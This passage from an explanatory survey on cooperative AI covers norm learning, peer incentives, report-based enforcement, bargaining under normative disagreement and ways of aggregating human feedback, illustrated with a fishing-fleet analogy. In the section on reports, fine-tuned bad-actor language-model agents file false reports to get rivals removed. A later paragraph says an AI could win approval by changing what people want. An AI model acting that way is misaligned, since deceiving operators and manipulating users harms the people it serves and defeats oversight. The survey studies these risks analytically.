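If the sixth boat raids the bay, belief in the norm drops from 97% to 66%. The evidence is strongest when compliance involves a sacrifice. If the bay had no more fish than open water, each boat that stayed out would only about double the odds.

In the orchard experiment described earlier, the newcomer learnt most of the group's norms within 300 steps. Oldenburg and Tan contrast this with the millions of steps needed to learn from sanctions by trial and error. But their newcomer already knew how to plan and had a list of possible norms to choose from, whereas the classifier agents had to learn everything from images.

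The newcomer had the most trouble learning that a farmer was obliged to pay a cleaner in apples, and by the end it was only 40% confident that this obligation existed. The farmer had to run after the cleaner to pay it and often failed, so the newcomer tended to conclude that there was no obligation.

The researchers also tested whether norms survive when group members die and novices replace them. A prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Agents did not reliably pass on obligations even with lifespans of 600 steps, partly because each obligation applied to a single role and a novice had at most one other agent in that role to watch. In a third experiment, three agents that began without norms came to agree on some by trying out rules and watching one another, although many of the rules served no purpose.

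The agents did not punish each other in these experiments. The designers gave each agent an internal penalty for breaking any norm it believed in, so the results explain how agents can learn a norm's content but not why a selfish agent would obey it. A newcomer also learns the rule without its purpose. For example, a boat that is 97% sure it must stay out of the bay may not know that the rule protects spawning fish.

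### Rewards that agents pay one another

Peer incentives give selfish agents a motive to cooperate by letting them raise or lower one another's rewards during training. The simplest is a fixed fine. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a fine of 3 reduces the payoff for exploiting a cooperator from 5 to 2, which is less than the 3 for mutual cooperation. If the price of fish rises tenfold, the payoffs become 50, 30, 10 and 0. An exploiter then keeps 47 after the fine, so the fine no longer deters exploitation, even though the payoffs are in the same proportions as before.

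Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, propose a scheme called DRIVE that adjusts automatically. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts that figure from its own recent average and sends back the difference. The program adds the difference to the first agent's reward and subtracts it from the neighbour's. (With several neighbours, only the lowest difference counts.)

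If a raider gets 5 while its victim gets 0 and has been averaging 0, the difference is −5, so the raider ends up with 0 and the victim with 5. Cooperating now earns more than defecting, whether the other agent cooperates (3 versus 0) or defects (5 versus 1). Multiplying every payoff by ten doesn't change which choice earns more.

Altmann and colleagues prove that DRIVE favours cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma, but they don't prove that agents will always learn to cooperate. In their example, agents that learnt how much to reward one another cooperated under the original payoffs but stopped when the researchers rescaled them. DRIVE agents cooperated in both cases.

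DRIVE depends on honest reports, since a raider that claimed to have caught nothing would lose nothing. It also penalises whichever agent is ahead, even if that agent did nothing wrong. In the gift game, a gift takes 3 from the giver and brings the receiver only 1. Under DRIVE, an agent that accepted a gift and gave none would end up with −3, while two agents that both gave would get −2 each. An agent that gave to one that gave nothing would earn 1, whereas it would earn 0 if neither gave. DRIVE would therefore teach agents to exchange wasteful gifts.

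### Reports, true and false

Agents on an online platform can report one another to an operator that can remove them. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, used language models to simulate three such settings. Marketing agents competed for attention on social media, chatbots competed for users, and fishing crews shared a lake. Every agent received the norms in its instructions, and at first the operator immediately removed any agent that was reported.

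Half the agents were bad actors. In one version of the experiment, the researchers had fine-tuned them on bad medical advice and insecure code, both unrelated to the three settings. These agents broke the norms more often. In the marketing and chatbot settings, they also filed many false reports against competitors, and good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones. In the lake fishing setting, the bad actors mostly reported accurately. A marketer benefits from removing any rival, but a selfish fishing crew gains most from removing the crews that overfish.

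Ye and Steinhardt then tried better ways of handling reports. One was to have a small language model check each report, and another was to remove the reporter as well if the check found the report false. They also gave each agent a reliability score based on its record:

$$\rho = \frac{2 + v}{3 + v + f},$$

where $v$ is the number of its reports that proved valid and $f$ the number that proved false. A new agent starts at 0.67. The operator checks an accused agent only when the scores of those who reported it add up to at least 0.67.

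An agent can abuse this formula by mixing true reports with false ones. After five of each, its score is $7/13$, or 0.54, so two such agents can still trigger a check. The researchers' strongest version makes each false report count for more than the last. If the first counts as 3, the second as 6 and so on, the same record gives a score of $7/53$, or 0.13, so it takes six such agents to trigger a check.

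The table shows how well each method removed bad agents while sparing good ones when the bad agents were the fine-tuned models. Random removal would score 1.

| Response to a report | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Remove the accused** | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| **Check first** | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| **Check, and remove false reporters** | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| **Use reliability scores** | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
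| **Use scores with growing penalties** | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Removing false reporters did worse than chance among the chatbots, because good agents and the checker also made mistakes. Removal worked best when the instructions explicitly told bad agents to abuse the system. Growing penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and type of bad actor, so they are a safer choice for an operator who doesn't know what kind of agents to expect.

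These scores show which agents the operator removed, not whether the threat of removal taught the others to behave. The platform also wrote the norms in advance, so the agents' reactions helped enforce the norms but not form them.

### Reputation, mediators and contracts

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) told each language model to maximise its own points in four social dilemmas, without giving it a norm, and compared arrangements that can make cooperation profitable. It tested six models, counting Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning as two. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the results when simulated users switched to the models that earned most.

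| Arrangement | Average payoff | After switching |
|---|---|---|
| **A single round** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Repeated play with one partner** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **New partners, with their recent records** | 0.32 | Not measured |
| **New partners, with their partners' records too** | 0.23 | Not measured |
| **A mediator** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **A contract** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Repeated games had an 80% chance of continuing after each round, well above the 50% at which threats can sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma used here. The models proposed and voted on the terms of mediation and contracts. In the prisoner's dilemma, a mediator might promise to cooperate for both players if both delegate their decision, and to defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. A contract might require anyone who exploits a cooperator to compensate them. The payoffs in this version of the game are 3, 2,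 1 and 0, so a payment of 2 leaves the exploiter with 1 and the cooperator with 2. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does.

Reputation, where an agent's treatment of one partner affects how later partners treat it, was the least effective of these arrangements. Models defected against 80% to 100% of partners that had defected in the previous round, as a reputation system requires. But they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record, so a good reputation brought little benefit. Giving the models more information about past partners made matters worse.

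The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own points and the best strategic response, and almost never about conforming to a social norm. Under these arrangements, agents can cooperate while being completely indifferent to the other players. This cooperation also survives strong pressure to earn more, which cooperation based on goodwill may not.

### One persuasive teammate

Agents can also react to each other with arguments. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied the Red-Black Game, a prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five language models. In each of ten rounds, the members of a team state their recommendations in turn and then vote. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B on a larger model's cooperative arguments, using supervised fine-tuning rather than comparisons, and placed it in teams with unmodified copies of itself.

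Teams cooperated in 24.8% of rounds with no trained member, 62.2% with one, and 95.6% with five. When the single trained member could state its choice but not argue for it, teams cooperated in only 38% of rounds, so its reasons seem to have mattered more than its example. A loss of persuasion can't fully explain why teams with four trained members under the same restriction cooperated only 50% of the time, because four members can outvote the fifth without persuading it.

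Some of the effect lasted. After three trained members had brought their teams to full cooperation, the researchers replaced them with unmodified models, and cooperation fell to 82.5%. Cooperation stayed almost unchanged when the game was about sharing vaccines or safety research, but fell much further in a version that mentioned only colours and points. Hsing and colleagues suggest that the remaining agents can use a story to work out the reasons to cooperate again. The agents could also still see the results of earlier rounds, so they may just have continued a successful pattern.

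Persuasion works only if other agents hear it. In a different simulation, where agents met in pairs to trade, neutral agents traded with one another no more successfully when 40% of the population had cooperative training, and only slightly more successfully at 50%. Persuasion can also spread defection. One model trained to argue for defecting reduced cooperation among unmodified Llama models from 62% to 13%. The researchers left out cooperative arguments that justified retaliation, so a team that accepts the remaining arguments may keep cooperating with a team that exploits it.

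### Hadfield's argument for learning from living norms

Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, thinks these social processes should be central to alignment. In her view, showing people two options, recording which they prefer and building the answers into a model rests on a mistaken picture of human values, in which preferences are objects inside people's heads that a developer can extract.

In Hadfield's account, people in a cooperative group can specialise only if they trust one another to share, so the group needs a common judgement of what is acceptable. That judgement has to be stable enough for people to plan around and flexible enough to cope with new members and circumstances. Groups achieve this through institutions, which for Hadfield include courts and legislatures but also ordinary conversations about whether somebody behaved badly. These processes partly shape what people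 value, so a record of people's preferences captures one moment in a changing system.

She objects to written principles for a similar reason. A constitution has to use general terms such as "due process" to last for generations, so it needs courts to decide what those terms require in a particular case. A model that has only the document has no way to settle disputes about its meaning.

Hadfield concludes that developers should build agents with "normative competence", the ability to work out the rules of an unfamiliar community as a person could. She expects such agents to learn most by watching what people punish, because punishment sustains the rules. At the time of her talk, her group was testing whether newcomers built on language models do better when instructed to pay attention to punishment. She also calls for digital institutions that agents could consult as an authority on what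 a community accepts.

If the fish moved to a new bay, a normatively competent boat could learn from the horns there to avoid it. This is an advantage, but developers could still use comparisons to teach a model to recognise what different communities approve of, provided they recorded which community each judge came from and what its members had been doing.

### Bad norms and the cost of enforcing them

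An agent that is good at learning norms will also learn bad ones. Vinitsky and colleagues found that some groups settled on planting blue berries, which no agent preferred, because the agents happened to do so early on and then punished those who didn't. A fleet could just as easily learn to sound its horns at any boat that leaves fish for the villagers. Hadfield argues that groups with stable and adaptable institutions tend to thrive and spread, but a group can thrive while treating outsiders badly.

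Pointless rules are a weaker objection, because Hadfield found in earlier work that they can help keep a system of norms stable. Suppose a fleet requires every boat to have a white bow. A newcomer can learn whether the fleet enforces its rules by watching how others react to an unpainted bow, without anyone having to raid the bay. Following the rule still takes paint, and a fleet with a hundred such rules would spend much of its time on them.

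Enforcement raises the problem of moral hazard again. The whole fleet gains when one boat chases off a raider, but only that boat bears the burden of the chase, so each would rather leave it to another. The classifier norm model avoids this problem by rewarding agents for punishing. In the cleaning game, the bonus for an approved punishment was 1 point, the same as for an apple. Real owners would have to be willing to build a similar incentive into their boats.

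Sanctions also depend on their target remembering them. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for knowledge bases that many AI agents maintain together, points out that some agents keep no memory between tasks, so a warning may not change what they do next. It therefore combines warnings with technical limits, such as restricting how often an offending agent can act. These limits contain the damage even if the agent learns nothing.

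### Complying to avoid the horns

An agent that obeys only to avoid sanctions is complying superficially, so testers remove the sanction to see whether the behaviour continues. In the berry game, for example, agents took on the colour of the berry they had last planted and turned grey after eating, so a grey agent looked like a free rider and attracted punishment. Once nearly the whole field was one colour, little useful replanting remained, and agents that had done their share turned grey as well. They learnt to keep recolouring berries, whether or not it was useful, so that the others wouldn't mistake them for free riders. Vinitsky and colleagues had to change the rules of the game to stop this.

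Fear of sanctions can still protect the fish as long as the group already punishes the right things, but it fails when the fish move to a new bay. Agents that have learnt only from past sanctions have no record of anyone being punished there, so they predict no disapproval and don't sound their horns when the first boat raids it. At least one agent has to know why the old bay was off limits before any of them will sound a horn at the new one.

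## What happens when people disagree about the norm?

Boat owners who all want to protect the spawning bay can still disagree about how to share the fish they catch elsewhere. The prisoner's dilemma does not include this difficulty because it has one obvious way to cooperate. Many real situations have several, and each side prefers a different one.

### Two fair ways to share a net

Suppose it takes two boats to haul a large net. Each morning, their crews choose separately between the north and south ends of the lake. In the north, the current carries most of the fish to boat 1's side. If the boats go to different ends, neither catches anything. The table gives their catches in crates, with boat 1's first.

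| | Boat 2 goes north | Boat 2 goes south |
|---|---|---|
| **Boat 1 goes north** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Boat 1 goes south** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Neither boat gains by abandoning the other, so neither has a reason to defect. But boat 1's owner can argue for the north, where the boats land five crates instead of four, and boat 2's owner can argue for the south, where the boats get equal shares.

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses these payoffs as an example of a bargaining problem, a game with several efficient equilibria in which the players disagree about which is best. An equilibrium is efficient if no player can do better without another doing worse. The paper describes the players' principles as welfare functions, which score an outcome using every player's return. Three common welfare functions give different answers here.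 In the last column, the boats toss a coin each morning and both follow it, which brings them 3 and 1.5 crates on average.

| Welfare function | What it maximises | North | South | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian** | Total | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| **Egalitarian** | Lowest return | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| **Nash** | Product of the returns | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |

Normative disagreement occurs when developers separately train agents on welfare functions that conflict. Not every dispute between players is a normative disagreement. If the choice were between returns of (15, 10) and (1, 11), the second player would prefer the latter, but no impartial welfare function would choose it. If the north gave (3, 2) and the south gave (2, 3), a coin toss would satisfy every impartial welfare function. The difficult cases are asymmetric games, such as the one with the net.

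### Same goodwill, different norms

Stastny and colleagues tested two kinds of agents that usually learn to cooperate. One kind used LOLA, the opponent-shaping method described earlier. The other used a form of tit-for-tat from Lerer and Peysakhovich, which trains one policy for cooperating and another for punishing a partner that deviates. The researchers adapted it so the cooperative policy could maximise any welfare function. They trained agents in pairs and then swapped partners.

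In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents still cooperated with new partners. In the bargaining problems, cooperation fell slightly when the new partners had the same welfare function and sharply when they had different ones. The LOLA agents had no assigned welfare function, but in the repeated net game some pairs settled on one outcome and some on the other, and agents from different pairs then failed to coordinate. Developers can therefore create a normative disagreement without choosing a norm.

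A second bargaining problem also included a temptation to defect. Two agents moved around a grid with two coins. They could collect one coin only by stepping on it together, and only a particular agent could take the other. Always collecting the shared coin gave the highest total reward but benefited one agent more, so under a welfare function that penalised inequality, the other agent could sometimes take its private coin. In the table, 0 means cooperation failed completely and 1 means the result was the best possible under at least one of the two welfare functions.

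| Norm of one agent | Other agent wants highest total | Other agent wants less inequality | Other agent accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Highest total** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Less inequality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Accepts either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The same two norms scored 0.12 in one arrangement and 0.92 when the agents exchanged roles, probably because the disadvantaged agent causes a conflict only if it cares about inequality. It then takes its private coin, and a partner that cares only about the total treats this as defection and punishes it. A disadvantaged agent that cares only about the total leaves the coin alone, so its partner has no reason to punish it.

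### Agents that can change their norm

The agents in the last row and column of that table are norm-adaptive, which means they can follow different norms in different circumstances. Each starts with one welfare function from a list and picks again from the list if its partner seems to be following another one. It punishes only behaviour that it cannot explain as a different norm. Making one agent adaptive raised the worst score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was adaptive. In the net game, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists had no welfare function in common.

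But flexibility has a disadvantage, because a flexible boat always gives way to a stubborn one. Suppose two flexible boats soon settle on one end of the lake and are equally likely to choose either end. Choosing which kind of boat to send out then becomes a new game between the owners.

| | Boat 2 is flexible | Boat 2 insists on the south |
|---|---|---|
| **Boat 1 is flexible** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
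| **Boat 1 insists on the north** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each owner does best to insist if the other is flexible and to be flexible if the other insists, so their disagreement about where to fish becomes one about who should give way. Stastny and colleagues show that better programming cannot remove this trade-off. If each boat uses a policy that the other cannot exploit, but the two policies belong to different norms, boat 1 can get at most 2 and boat 2 at most 1, which is less in total than under either norm. To do better than this with partners that follow other norms, a boat must use a policy that can be exploited.

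These experiments also made agreement easier than it would be in practice. The researchers supplied the list of welfare functions, and the agents knew each other's rewards. Owners who had to report what a crate was worth to them might exaggerate.

### How pooled comparisons pick a winner

The people who judge clips disagree too, and developers usually pool their choices into one reward model. Suppose 70 of 100 judges slightly prefer that boats fish every day, while the other 30 think fishing on the day of a village festival is seriously wrong. Each judge compares a clip of festival fishing with a clip of boats staying in harbour. The pooled reward for fishing is higher by $\ln(70/30)$, or 0.85, because the labels record only which clip each judge chose, not how strongly they felt.

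Training then magnifies the majority's lead. If the original policy fished on half of all festival days, training with a penalty strength of $\beta = 1$ raises that to 70%, $\beta = 0.2$ raises it to 98.6%, and $\beta = 0.1$ raises it to 99.98%. The boats then almost never follow the norm held by 30% of the judges, but anyone who looks only at the average reward will see an improvement.

With more than two options, the one most judges prefer can lose. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that pooled training ranks options by the Borda count, in which an option earns a point each time a judge prefers it to another. Suppose 60 judges want boats to share the catch equally and 40 want shares to depend on crew size. If the clips show only these two plans, equal sharing wins. Suppose the clips also show a third plan, which divides the catch by crew size but lands it an hour late, and everyone thinks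 this is slightly worse than landing on time. Dividing by crew size and landing on time then wins with 140 points to equal sharing's 120.

| Plan | Points from each of the 60 | Points from each of the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal shares** | 2 | 0 | 120 |
| **By crew size** | 1 | 2 | 140 |
| **By crew size, an hour late** | 0 | 1 | 40 |

Sharing by crew size now wins, although none of the judges have changed their minds about fairness. The 60 judges could reverse the result by pretending to prefer the late landing to the punctual one, which would change the totals to 120, 80 and 100. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that judges have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) cites work showing that giving some comparisons more weight can protect the ranking against near-copies, but this does not stop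 judges from misreporting.

A reward model can even contradict a unanimous choice. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proved this for rewards that are a weighted sum of fixed features. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the proof uses two nearly identical options that every judge ranks the same way. Such options get nearly equal scores whatever the weights, so ranking them wrongly hardly increases the loss, and the model will do so if that improves its predictions elsewhere. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes an algorithm that makes fewer such errors than the linear Bradley-Terry model.

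### A reward model for each group

Multi-party RLHF fits a separate reward to each group's comparisons, which keeps the disagreement visible, and then combines the rewards using a welfare function that the developers choose openly. Suppose three groups score three plans as follows, with each score measured relative to what that group would get with no agreement.

| Plan | Group scores | Total | Product | Lowest |
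|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 9, 9, 1 | 19 | 81 | 1 |
| **B** | 8, 5, 3 | 16 | 120 | 3 |
| **C** | 4, 4, 4 | 12 | 64 | 4 |

Plan A has the highest utilitarian welfare and plan B has the highest Nash welfare. Plan C is best under leximin, which ranks plans by the score of the worst-off group. If two plans tie on that score, leximin compares the next-worst-off group, so a plan with scores of 4, 4 and 5 would rank above plan C.

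This approach needs more data. Fitting rewards for five groups from scratch takes about five times as many comparisons as fitting one, and a small group has few members to provide them. Groups with some tastes in common can share part of the model, which reduces the number of comparisons needed. Errors about a single group also matter more. If the program overestimates the third group's score for plan B by 1.5, leximin will switch from C to B.

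Comparisons also don't show whether a point on one group's scale is worth as much as a point on another's. A group that chooses one plan over another 95% of the time gets about three times the score difference of a group that does so 73% of the time. Utilitarian welfare therefore gives the first group's view about three times the weight, even if that group just answers more carefully. Nash welfare avoids this, since multiplying all of one group's scores by three leaves the order of the products unchanged. But it still needs a starting point for each group, which comparisons alone don't provide.

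Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues proved in *MaxMin-RLHF* that a single reward cannot properly represent sufficiently diverse preferences. Their method alternates between guessing each judge's group and fitting a reward to each group's choices, so it doesn't need group labels. It then trains the model to do as well as possible for the worst-off group. This protects the villagers who keep the festival, but it also gives great influence to any group that dislikes every option, or pretends to. Somebody still has to choose whether to maximize the total, the product or the lowest score, which is what the owners of the two boats were arguing about.

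### Copying a group's unwritten norm

Another approach leaves the choice of norm to the group. In *Social Contract AI* (Fränken, Kwok and colleagues, 2023), an assistant based on GPT-4 inferred a norm by watching simulated users play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. The assistant wrote a policy in words and revised it after each of five rounds of training.

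When all the users followed the same norm, the assistant's offers closely matched theirs after one revision. The researchers then mixed selfish users, who offered nothing, with altruistic users, who offered everything. With 80% selfish users, about 80% of the 20 runs produced a selfish assistant and the rest produced an altruistic one. A fleet that used this method would in effect choose one norm at random, weighted by how many members held each one, even though its members might have preferred a compromise.

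The learned norm also failed to carry over from dollars to grams of medicine. An assistant that had learnt to be selfish with money made offers of medicine that mostly reflected its starting policy, which the researchers had set to altruistic. The assistant had no evidence about what this group would do with medicine, though its offers were not obviously wrong, since people who are selfish with money might well share medicine. The method resembles the learning from living communities that Hadfield recommends, so it too can pick up bad norms.

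### Training models to negotiate

People who disagree can also negotiate. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B without human comparisons by having it negotiate with a copy of itself. The two copies received opposing aims, such as cutting costs and raising quality, and a dilemma to resolve within seven turns. GPT-4o-mini judged whether they had agreed, then scored their solution from 0 to 5 for "collective agency", a goal that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. Copies that failed to agree scored 0.

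The algorithm compared eight negotiations over the same dilemma. If seven ended in solutions worth 4 and one ended without agreement, the seven would each get an advantage of about 0.4 and the failure about −2.6. Training would therefore discourage whatever the model had said in the failed negotiation.

A different model, GPT-5.2, judged the results on 100 new dilemmas. The table shows the percentage of consistent verdicts that preferred the first model's way of resolving the conflict.

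| Comparison | Win rate |
|---|---|
| **Trained to negotiate, against the original model** | 63.0 |
| **Trained alone on the same goal, against the original model** | 41.8 |
| **Trained to negotiate, against trained alone** | 72.8 |

Training the model alone on collective agency, without negotiation, made it worse at resolving conflicts, so having a good goal was not enough for it to learn to deal with people who disagree. On open-ended questions, the negotiating model did worse than the model trained alone, winning only 40% of comparisons on collective agency. Anantaprayoon and colleagues did not test which part of their method caused the improvement, so practice with dilemmas may have mattered more than the negotiation.

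During training, the agreement rate rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds needed fell from 2.3 to 1.9. The researchers note that faster agreement may mean premature compromise. In one of their examples of this risk, a therapist learns that a client committed a crime for which someone else is in prison. One copy of the model had to defend confidentiality and the other justice, and the trained model proposed persuading the client to confess. The judge favored this answer, but if the client refuses, the therapist still faces the same choice.

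The negotiators also had little reason to bargain hard, because they shared a reward and were instructed to consider the other side's aim. Outside training, a model that concedes easily may meet someone who takes advantage of it. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that people consistently proposed fair trades without an explicit incentive to do so. The paper warns that people may bargain more aggressively once they recognise that a model concedes easily, and that repeated dealings with greedy agents could weaken people's own norms of fairness.

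### Agreed standards instead of pooled preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that developers should stop treating people's combined preferences as the target. They point out that developers usually ask RLHF judges which answer is more helpful or less harmful, so the judges' choices are evidence about a standard for assistants rather than about what the judges personally want. Counting votes is a poor way to apply such a standard. If most judges fail to notice a form of discrimination, for example, the pooled reward won't penalize it. It may be better to give more weight to the people it harms, who are also likely to know more about it.

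They want the people affected by an AI system to negotiate standards for its role, instead of pooling everyone's preferences. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, and an assistant would serve its user without harming others. They expect people to agree on such standards more easily than on a single scale for ranking every outcome. Different systems could also follow different standards, so nobody would have to build one system to serve humanity's combined preferences, a goal they consider politically unrealistic.

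People may not agree on standards either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that designers could use the norms people would hypothetically agree to, and that each party can run its own system if it hardly affects outsiders. They accept that disagreement is more dangerous when systems seriously harm others, and hope that people would at least negotiate minimum safety standards.

The second reply doesn't help on the lake, where every boat's catch affects the others. The first reply needs a theory of what the owners would agree to, and the utilitarian, egalitarian and Nash principles give three different answers in the net game. Requiring a standard that nobody could reasonably reject would exclude extreme demands, but it might still allow both north and south. The proposal is more convincing about who should settle the question than about how to find the answer.

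Negotiation also assumes that people's aims are their own. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through their interactions with AI systems. A system could then win approval by changing what people want, and people who had depended on the system for years might negotiate a standard that favors it.

Pairwise comparisons would still be useful under agreed standards, but judges would pick the clip that breaks a rule the village and the fleet had negotiated, rather than the clip they prefer. The 100 judges who split 70 to 30 over the festival might nearly all agree on which clip that is, even if many of them disliked the rule. The boats would then learn the agreement from these labels instead of the majority's taste. The judges would split again as soon as the boats met a case that the agreement did not cover, such as a festival that falls on the only calm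 day of the month.
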